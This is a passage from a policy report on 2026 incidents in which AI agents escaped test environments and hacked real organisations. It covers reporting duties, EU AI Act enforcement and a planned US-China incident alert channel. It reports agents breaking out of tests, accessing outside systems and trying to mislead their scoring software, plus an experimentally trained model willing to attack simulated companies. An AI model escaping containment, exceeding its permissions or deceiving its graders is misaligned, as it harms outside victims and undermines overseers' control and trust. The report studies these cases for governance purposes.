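The law gave developers few firm deadlines for reporting incidents like these. California's SB 53, which makes developers publish safety frameworks, also requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority. But most of the definition depends on death, injury or a catastrophe. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this part covers OpenAI's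 agents, which tried to mislead the software that scored them during a test of hacking, not deception.

The European Union's code of practice has a shorter deadline. Companies that signed it should send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. It is disputed whether European law covers tests of unreleased models, and the European Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their tests of such models.

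OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their incidents soon after discovering them. OpenAI went public two days after its alert. Anthropic began notifying organisations three days after identifying the incidents and published after six. Both would have met California's 15-day limit if it applied. Anthropic's public post came a day after the European limit, but that limit is for reports to the authorities, which a company can send before it tells the public. Google's speed can't be measured the same way without a date of discovery, but at least 110 days passed between the May intrusions and its confirmation.

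The much longer delays came before discovery, when no reporting deadline had started to run. Anthropic's staff took at least 85 days to identify the earliest April incident and at least six months to notice the January one. Under a law requiring publication within one day of discovery, the victims and the public would have learned of the incidents at most five days sooner. Anthropic could have found the earliest April incident nearly three months sooner by checking its test records every week.

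Ordinary breach laws don't fill this gap, since they mostly bind the organisation that lost the data. European data-protection law, for example, gives an organisation 72 hours to tell its regulator after it becomes aware of a personal data breach. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Only Anthropic had records showing what had happened, so the 72 hours could not have begun until it told them.

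In a letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements, and disclosure obligations. Combining these makes sense because a duty to disclose does little for victims if developers have no duty to monitor their own tests.

### Who acted on the warnings

OpenAI's disclosure had the best-documented effect. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's post and named the post as the reason. Within four more days, it was contacting organisations that had not known about the intrusions. Both companies belong to the Forum, whose agreement covers model autonomy and hacking, but Anthropic did not credit a private warning for its review. Members may have privately exchanged further details afterwards.

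The details OpenAI published about the Hugging Face incident also helped a competitor design tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes simulated tests based partly on those details. Anthropic used the tests to compare its public models with one it had deliberately trained in flawed environments that rewarded cheating. The deliberately trained model was willing to break out of its simulated test and attack simulated outside companies, but the public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

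Anthropic also changed its rules for outside testers after its own incidents and a separate one at AISI, which AISI reported on 4 August, a week after noticing it. Organisations that test unreleased Claude models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to agree to several practices:

- block internet access by default, and check before each test that the block works;
- confirm that the model can solve the exercise without leaving it;
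- tell the model which systems it may attack, and phrase limits as instructions instead of descriptions;
- monitor runs as they happen, and stop any that go out of bounds.

The point about phrasing came from experience with test instructions that falsely told Claude it had no internet access, when they could have told it not to use the internet. Anthropic can make these practices a condition of access to its models, so it has more influence over testers than the Forum has over its members.

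Two other warnings led to action. After its agents exploited flaws in the software, OpenAI told the software's maker about them and then worked with the maker to check the patches. Hugging Face reported that commercial AI models had refused to help analyse the attack because they could not tell its staff from attackers, so it had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines to study more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI then added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access programme.

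There is weaker evidence that shared reports influenced other developers or governments. Anthropic had urged other developers to review their tests, and Meta confirmed its incident six days later, but it is unclear whether Meta acted on that advice or had already found the incident. It is also unclear whether any government changed a rule because of a single company's notice. These incidents may have influenced the White House accord's clause on unintended hacking, but none of the signatories publicly attributed the clause to a particular report.

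The most valuable warning may have been one in January that Anthropic's tests had an open connection to the internet, but neither Anthropic nor the security firm Irregular knew this until July. Irregular built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents and ran the test in which Google's Gemini reached three victims. The intrusions in Anthropic's tests in January and April came before the one in Google's in May. If Anthropic or Irregular had noticed the connection in January, Irregular could have checked the tests it was running for other developers, and Google's models might never have left theirs.

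## The European Union's binding rules and its requests for access

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves what to disclose about their models' break-ins, but they have less choice in the European Union. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to control the risk of cyberattacks and to answer questions from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. But few frontier developers are European, and the law does not entitle European defenders to use a restricted American model.

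### What the law and its code require

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies its duties on cyberattack risk to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Regulators therefore don't have to show that anyone designed the model for hacking, which avoids the trouble that the Wassenaar states had with intrusion software.

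Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives developers of these models four duties. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which is much more specific than the article.

| Duty under the Act | What the code adds |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would | Normally use qualified independent evaluators as well, and give their reports to the regulator |
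| Assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using the model | Send the regulator a report on the model's risks and safeguards before release |
| Report serious incidents without undue delay | Send a first report within two days of learning of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, or five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Protect the model and the hardware it runs on | Guard unreleased weights against intruders and disloyal staff |

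The code's safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), names "cyber offence" as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. It defines this as the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. A model could do so by making attacks much easier for unskilled people, or by making skilled attackers much more effective, for example by automatically finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits.

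Under the code, each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and promises to go ahead only if the model meets them, much as in clause IV of the Seoul commitments. The code sets no score at which a model becomes too dangerous to sell. The main difference from Seoul is that a regulator sees the reasoning. According to ALLAI (2025), signatories must submit their report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, before they put the model on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time.

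The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, and no Chinese developer is on the list. Companies that don't sign still have the same legal duties if they sell in the EU, but they must show compliance another way. They can also expect closer scrutiny and larger fines than signatories, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

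### The Commission's powers

Since August the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with at most $1 million for each violation of California's SB 53.

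Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can keep a model off the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that it can only impose fines. But the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* includes the power to ask a developer to limit a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Both descriptions are partly right, because the Act calls this step a request but lets the Commission fine a developer that ignores one. Scannell also doubted that a restriction would matter if people could still get the model online, a serious problem for open-weight models.

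The Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for when these fail. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

### Five months to get Mythos

European officials began asking for access to Claude Mythos before they had any power to compel it. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, asking that ENISA get access to the model. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. Meanwhile, OpenAI had offered its own security model. IAPP reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier warned that once the AI Office's powers began, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access".

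Commission officials went to San Francisco at the end of May to ask for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that within days Anthropic had agreed to let ENISA join Project Glasswing. This was only an offer, although some reports in June treated it as access already granted. The EU still had to set up a secure way of using the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. An ENISA source quoted by Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* said that future access had "not yet been confirmed".

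The two sides then argued for months about what ENISA could do with the model, and the American export order interrupted the talks in June. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA could use it only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. OpenAI was much quicker, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September.

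ENISA got Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the Commission's powers took effect, but the timing is weak evidence that the Act secured access. Anthropic made its offer two months before the powers began, and the export order explains part of the delay afterwards. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* calls the episode one of the first clear examples of the Act at work, though it notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement. Regnier's warning may have helped to produce the offer, but so may the parliamentary letter, the bad publicity or OpenAI's competing offer.

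The legal power would also have been a poor substitute for the agreement. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it or check compliance, but ENISA wanted to learn how to defend European systems with it. The Act does not oblige Anthropic to let organizations such as a Spanish hospital or a Polish power company scan their own software with Mythos.

### The July action plan

The European Commission tried to address that gap on 7 July, a week after the export order ended. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who can use frontier models. The plan accepts that safety concerns may justify restricted release, and objects mainly to the secrecy of the criteria.

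The plan's main measure is a "European Blueprint" for access, due by the end of 2026. The Commission and ENISA will write access criteria and security conditions for different kinds of applicant, such as public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security firms and researchers. Developers could use these criteria instead of working out for themselves which European organisations to trust. Developers would also tell the EU early about planned access programmes. All of this is guidance, and the plan explicitly creates no new obligations for developers.

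The blueprint should also say what the EU will do if a developer or a foreign government, implicitly the United States, withdraws access. The plan doesn't yet describe these emergency measures, and its main suggestion for getting models is that member states might buy access jointly. Joint buying could give small countries better terms, but it would not have helped in June, when Anthropic could not legally serve any of them.

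ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are to build a secure platform, also by the end of 2026, where operators can test AI on simulated versions of critical systems. Participants will pay their own costs and use their own AI accounts, so the platform will not help an organisation that a developer has refused access. In 2027 the Commission plans to support a European centre for evaluating models' risks, because most of the leading outside evaluators are based elsewhere.

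The plan is more practical about fixing flaws. It says AI finds flaws faster than it can help fix them, which is consistent with the backlog that Glasswing created for open-source maintainers. A pilot campaign is meant to pair maintainers of critical open-source software with sponsors who can lend them skilled people, models or tools. Sponsorship is voluntary, so the result will depend on how many governments and companies offer staff.

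The Commission eventually wants Europe to have its own frontier models. It estimates that this would take "hundreds of billions of euro", most of it private money, and warns that without such models Europe will remain a user of systems "that others can suddenly switch off". For comparison, the EU is putting €200 million into AI security research by the end of its current long-term budget. The German Marshall Fund considers full technological independence neither achievable nor practical, and expects Europe to move national security data to European systems first while businesses keep using American ones.

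### The first test of the law

The summer's break-ins gave the Commission a reason to use its new powers almost immediately. It was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia in late August, its first regulatory move under the Act.

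That number probably overstates the attention to security. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright, and a smaller set went to selected developers of the most advanced models. The smaller set covered how developers stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor use after release.

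The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after finding the documents they had voluntarily provided insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission's questions to leading developers included whether they run models in environments the models cannot escape, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 9 October the AI Office's scientific advisers held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

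Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Officials also wanted to know whether the intrusions had affected any EU-based organisation. By 6 December the Commission would confirm only that it had sent the requests and was "currently assessing the replies", according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

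### Does the law cover a test that goes wrong?

Any investigation will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing and development of a model before the developer puts it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models that developers are still using for research or prototyping. OpenAI's agents were running unreleased models in a test when they attacked Hugging Face. A literal reading suggests that the Act's duties had not yet begun.

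The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. OpenAI intended its test to stay inside the laboratory, so to deny the exemption on this ground, the Commission would have to treat the accidental attack on a real company as such a trial.

The Commission has suggested another route, telling MLex that a developer's internal use of a model might count as putting it on the market. Its earlier guidance gives this some support. The European Commission (2024) explained that a developer which builds a model into its own product or service has placed the model on the market. Purely internal processes are exempt, but not if the model poses systemic risk. This reasoning would apply more easily to a company whose staff use an unreleased model in their daily work than to one that only tests it.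 The Act also counts a company's own use of a system only if the use is in the EU, which would be hard to show for tests run on computers in the United States.

A third argument, which seems stronger, rests on Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Before a model is released, the developer can argue that this duty does not yet apply. Once the model is on sale in the EU, the Commission can ask how the developer assessed the risks of building and testing it, and whether an escape showed that the assessment was poor. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument works only after release, so it cannot be applied to a model that stays internal. The exemption also does not cover tests of a model that was already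 on the market, so the Commission will need to establish whether each model was on the market when it was tested.

The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, when the duties had applied for almost a year but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that nobody can read the Act as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes and acts in the real world. His argument, which rests on the law's purpose, is a good reason to want the Act to cover such cases, but a court would still need a provision that does. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to say soon how it reads the exemption. If the exemption does cover escaped models, he thinks the law needs an update, because the danger begins as soon as the technology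 exists, even if the public can't yet buy it. The Commission plans to judge each incident separately, which Lagodinsky called "not enough for legal certainty".

### What legal force has added

The Act's clearest benefit so far is that the Commission could demand better documents when it found the companies' voluntary ones inadequate. The Act also allows fines for refusing to answer or giving incorrect information. Neither AISI nor anyone acting under the White House accord has these powers. The Act also applies to companies that sell in the EU but never made a pledge.

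The Commission has not published the answers, so nobody outside it can yet tell whether they contained anything new. By early December it had not announced a fine, a market restriction or a compulsory evaluation of any model over cyberattack risk. This is partly ordinary delay, since four months is a short time for a regulator to investigate a large company and defend the result in court. Politics may also make the Commission cautious. The Next Web notes that Washington increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue, and that the Commission has agreed to cut back parts of the Act to help European companies compete.

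The public has so far learned much more about what frontier models can do from Britain's voluntary system than from the EU's binding rules. AISI had no legal right to see Mythos Preview, yet it published test results within days of Anthropic's announcement. In September, a White House request suspended AISI's access. Such a request cannot suspend the Commission's right to access, but the European evaluation centre that would help the Commission use that right is not due until 2027.

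## The US-China talks and the planned AI incident channel

European law covers any developer that sells in the EU, but no regulator has power over both American and Chinese developers. Restricting both requires an agreement between their governments. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They have not agreed to limit AI-enabled hacking, and by mid-November they had not said publicly which kinds of incidents would call for a warning.

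### From Geneva to New York

The two countries held their first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but the delegations were badly matched. The US sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, while the US saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results "modest".

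Later in 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written ahead of the 2026 talks, describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. It adds that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

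*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that alarm about Claude Mythos Preview in both capitals revived the idea, leading officials to explore an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The article also quotes someone who had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the Geneva dialogue and who said the team "didn't seem particularly interested in it."

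On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the American and Chinese leaders had agreed at their summit that month to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, soybeans and beef but does not mention AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did discuss the AI talks in May, and Quartz (2026) reports that he wanted them to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors and thought meetings could begin within four to eight weeks.

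The talks began about four months later. In July the governments had not settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss. Quartz cited one source as saying China would spend the next month deciding which ministries to send. China now wanted technical engagement more than political talks, which would have suited the American team in Geneva. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, expected the officials to try to agree on "basic terms, like what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

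Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI exchange as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. The United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) reported. American officials reportedly also suggested that laboratories in both countries police themselves and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. This suggestion would have required something like the Frontier Model Forum's information exchange, but with Chinese members, and does not appear in the AI terms the governments published that week.

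### What the two governments agreed in September

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Hours later, the White House published a fact sheet announcing the dialogue and the incident channel in three sentences. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs then published almost the same three sentences in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages.

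| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a communication channel | The same |

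The two governments' texts differ only slightly. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", but that Beijing kept writing "AI". A meeting in October would have fit the American text but not the Chinese one. Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, so they evidently counted the New York talks as the first.

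Neither passage mentions hacking, model testing or distillation. Officials raised those subjects afterwards, and one side's description does not commit the other. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters that the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), but his ministry's list of eight results does not include that promise.

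Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. Both leaders had already rejected calls from the American technology industry for a slowdown, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

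ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the summit as having produced no major breakthroughs. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on working-level contact could make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders. The two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could matter for AI too, since soldiers may be the first to suspect that a failing network is under attack.

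### The November meetings

Bessent had said Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit on 18 and 19 November. The evening before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had announced no separate date for the officials' exchange.

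The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen and disagreed. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump described regulation as a threat to innovation, while Xi wanted people to stay in control of AI. An incident channel is compatible with both positions because it does not require anyone to limit AI development. But Trump's position leaves little room for the "globally applicable rules and standards" that Wang asked for in October, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

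It is unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place, in Shenzhen or elsewhere, and neither government is known to have announced a result. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), the notice for an online discussion on 23 November, still treats both the dialogue and the channel as works in progress.

### How an alert would work

Suppose an American developer's agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's records system. The table shows how an alert would move through the channel and compares each step with the governments' public statements.

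| Step | What would happen in the example | What the governments have settled publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer finds the intrusion and tells Washington, which judges it serious enough to report | Bessent spoke of "serious" incidents; nobody has defined them |
| Sender | An American office that is always staffed sends the alert | Either government may send one; neither has named an office |
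| Recipient | A Chinese duty officer gets it and knows which ministry can reach the hospital | Undefined |
| Content | When the agent got in, what traces it left, whether anyone intended the attack and whether it has stopped | Undefined |
| Response | China confirms receipt, checks the hospital's network and asks questions before it blames the US government | Undefined |

Something similar to this example has already happened. EconoTimes reports that during an internal exercise in June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health-insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack, but a Chinese ministry that found an American company's software inside a health system might suspect one. The Center for International Security and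 Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that governments that distrust each other could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as deliberate escalation.

Governments can't alert each other to an incident until the developer discovers it. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion a week after the break-in ended, so even an instant message between governments would have arrived a week late. Governments would also depend on companies to report incidents to them. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, call private-sector involvement a missing element of the plan.

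Open-weight models make it harder to define which incidents should trigger a notice. Bessent described each country giving notice of serious incidents involving its own models. But if a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American bank, the developer has no record of the attack, and Beijing may learn of it from the news. A duty to report every incident "involving" a country's models would therefore require governments to report attacks they didn't know about. They could comply with a narrower duty to report what developers detect on their own systems.

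The recipient also has to decide whether to believe the alert. A spy agency whose intrusion is about to become public could use the channel to claim it was an accident. An alert is more believable if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything and includes traces that the victim can match against its own records, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July. The traces might also reveal a software flaw that the recipient could exploit elsewhere, so the sender would probably want to wait until the software's maker has a patch. Waiting would delay the warning, so the governments would need to decide in advance which takes priority.

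The United States and the Soviet Union settled most of these steps for missile launches in 1988. Each agreed to notify the other at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, giving the planned date, launch area and area of impact. The notices went between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two offices the countries had created for such messages. They have used the arrangement routinely for decades. Russia said it would keep sending notices even after it suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023.

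The 1988 agreement is easier to comply with than an AI incident channel would be, because a government plans its missile launches and radar would reveal them anyway. An AI alert concerns an event that nobody planned, and sending it may mean admitting something the other side would never have found.

The record between the United States and China is also less encouraging. According to Lim and Kok, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The two presidents had had a direct line since 1998, so equipment was probably not the problem. An angry government may refuse to take a call because answering would look like accepting an explanation.

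Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that designated contacts, emergency procedures and a system for classifying incidents would help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack both shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond.

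### What each side wants

American officials worry most about a Chinese model with the hacking ability of Mythos, particularly if its developer publishes the weights. If open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, as AISI estimated in July, one would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. China's government has reason to worry too, since criminals could use such a model against Chinese hospitals and banks as easily as American ones. In October, Moonshot said it had removed cyberattack material from one model's training data, but no agreement with the US government required it to.

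The American worry has become an open dispute over distillation, the training of a model on a rival's outputs. On 8 September, twelve days before Bessent met He, three US agencies including the NSA accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. Lim and Kok report that the firms included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Beijing called the accusation "groundless".

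Accusing Beijing of knowing about the campaigns is a weaker charge than accusing it of directing them. The Chinese government could later act against the firms without admitting that it was behind the campaigns. It could also ignore the accusation, because the copying helps Chinese companies.

If a model's safeguards block requests for exploits, someone copying it through distillation gets few examples of exploits to train on. But they can still collect millions of answers about ordinary programming, and a model that learns to program well from those answers also gets better at finding software flaws. An American developer that restricts only its security model may therefore still pass on some of the underlying ability through its public model.

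China mainly objects to American efforts to keep it behind. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lim and Kok report that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could limit its ability to catch up. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told them that China sees the "zero sum" mindset in Washington as the main problem. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators argue that more curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

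China is also outside several of the groups in which other countries discuss dangerous models, including the international network of AI testing institutes and the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. Beijing would help write the global rules Wang has called for. China has also built its own group, signing AI partnerships in Shanghai in July with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South.

The two governments could turn these complaints into bargaining demands in the safety talks. Brookings lists chip export controls, open-source models and China's access to American models among the issues they need to sort out. If Beijing demands looser chip controls in exchange for acting on distillation, American officials may conclude that it is using the safety talks to obtain chips. Chinese officials could conclude that the talks are meant to preserve an American lead if Washington refuses to discuss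 chips at all. Keeping the incident channel separate from the chip and distillation disputes would at least protect it if the other talks broke down.

Both governments also run hacking operations, and neither will send an alert about one it ordered. The NSA is reportedly testing how well Mythos finds weaknesses in Chinese networks, and Anthropic linked the group that misused Claude Code in 2025 to the Chinese state. The channel's purpose is to stop a government from mistaking an accident or a crime for a deliberate state attack. It adds nothing on deliberate attacks to the UN norms, under which states are already expected not to damage each other's critical infrastructure.

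### Why a limit on hacking ability is hard to verify

Limits on AI models' hacking abilities are harder to verify than limits on missiles. Missiles are large and take years to build in numbers. Satellites can photograph their silos, inspectors can count them at bases, and hiding one extra missile gains a country little. By contrast, a model's hacking ability is in a file of weights that staff can copy to another building without outsiders noticing, and one hidden model can run as thousands of copies.

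Even inspectors with access to the right file would have trouble measuring what the model can do. A government could show them a version with strict safeguards, like Fable 5, and give its hackers one with fewer, like Mythos 5. It could also submit a deliberately weakened model, or retrain the real one after the inspectors left. The model's everyday use would not reveal a violation either, because a bank's programmers and a military hacking unit may use the same model for similar tasks.

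A thorough inspection would itself be dangerous. The inspectors would need the model without its safeguards, so the country under inspection would be giving a rival's experts a working attack tool and perhaps a list of unpatched flaws. The inspectors would also have to reveal their test, and the other country could then train its next model to do badly on it. The American government classifies its cyber tests, so it is unlikely to share them with China.

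A limit on computing power would be easier to check, since large data centres need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. But it would restrict the use of AI for medical research and translation as well as hacking, and Beijing would probably see it as another chip control.

Some narrower promises would leave evidence that the other side could examine:

- **Not publishing the weights of models above an agreed test score.** Publication is visible to everyone, and either government could download a suspect model and test it. The test would have to remove the model's refusals first, as an attacker would.
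- **Keeping safeguards on hosted models.** Testers from each country could open ordinary accounts with the other's services and request exploits. Chinese testers might need special permission, because China's access to American models is unsettled. The check would cover only what the public can use.
- **Acting on reports of distillation.** An American developer could identify the accounts it suspects, and watch whether the copying stops after Beijing has spoken to the firms. The firms might just move to accounts that are harder to trace.
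- **Sending incident alerts.** A victim that later traces an intrusion to a developer's model can check whether its government ever received a warning. Nobody can check for alerts about intrusions that the victim never finds.

The promise to limit open-weight releases may be the hardest to obtain, although it is the easiest to verify. China would give up more than the United States because Chinese developers publish the strongest open-weight models. The White House would also have to limit its plan to make American open models a leading choice worldwide.

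In September 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama made a narrow agreement on hacking. Neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, but ordinary espionage remained allowed. Private security firms could look for violations because the victims were companies that hired them to investigate, and the firms did see fewer Chinese intrusions into American businesses. However, the decline had begun before the agreement, and in 2018 a senior NSA official accused China of breaking it. The agreement had also included a hotline, which did not prevent the dispute.

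### Negotiating now or widening the lead first

The argument for talking now rests partly on the short American lead. If Chinese developers are only months behind, Washington cannot expect to negotiate from a position of safety later, and nobody can recall model weights published in the meantime. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two countries went more than two years without an official AI dialogue as incidents multiplied. Xiao, who works at the same Tsinghua centre as Sun, argues that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition. Sun similarly thinks the notification mechanism depends on shared vulnerabilities and doesn't require the two sides to trust each other first.

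People who want the US to widen its lead first argue that losing it would be dangerous. Trump has said that slowing down would help China catch up, and in September he was reluctant to add guardrails for the same reason. Even Dario Amodei, in an essay that month calling for a slowdown, wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". A wider lead would give American defenders more time to repair software before a rival's spies had an equally good model. It might also give Washington more to offer or withhold in a negotiation.

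Their best argument is that an agreement neither side can verify would restrain the United States more than China, even if both had signed in good faith. American developers face scrutiny from journalists, courts and their own outspoken staff, so Washington would find it hard to break a limit in secret. Chinese developers face less of that scrutiny.

This is a good reason to be wary of a cap on hacking ability, but the plan to widen the lead also has problems. The lead is hard to widen while distillation works. The plan doesn't specify how large a lead would be enough, so there may never be a right time to negotiate. A government that is far behind has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it there. China might be more willing to bargain once its models can threaten American networks and its own hospitals are equally exposed, but the policy is meant to prevent that situation.

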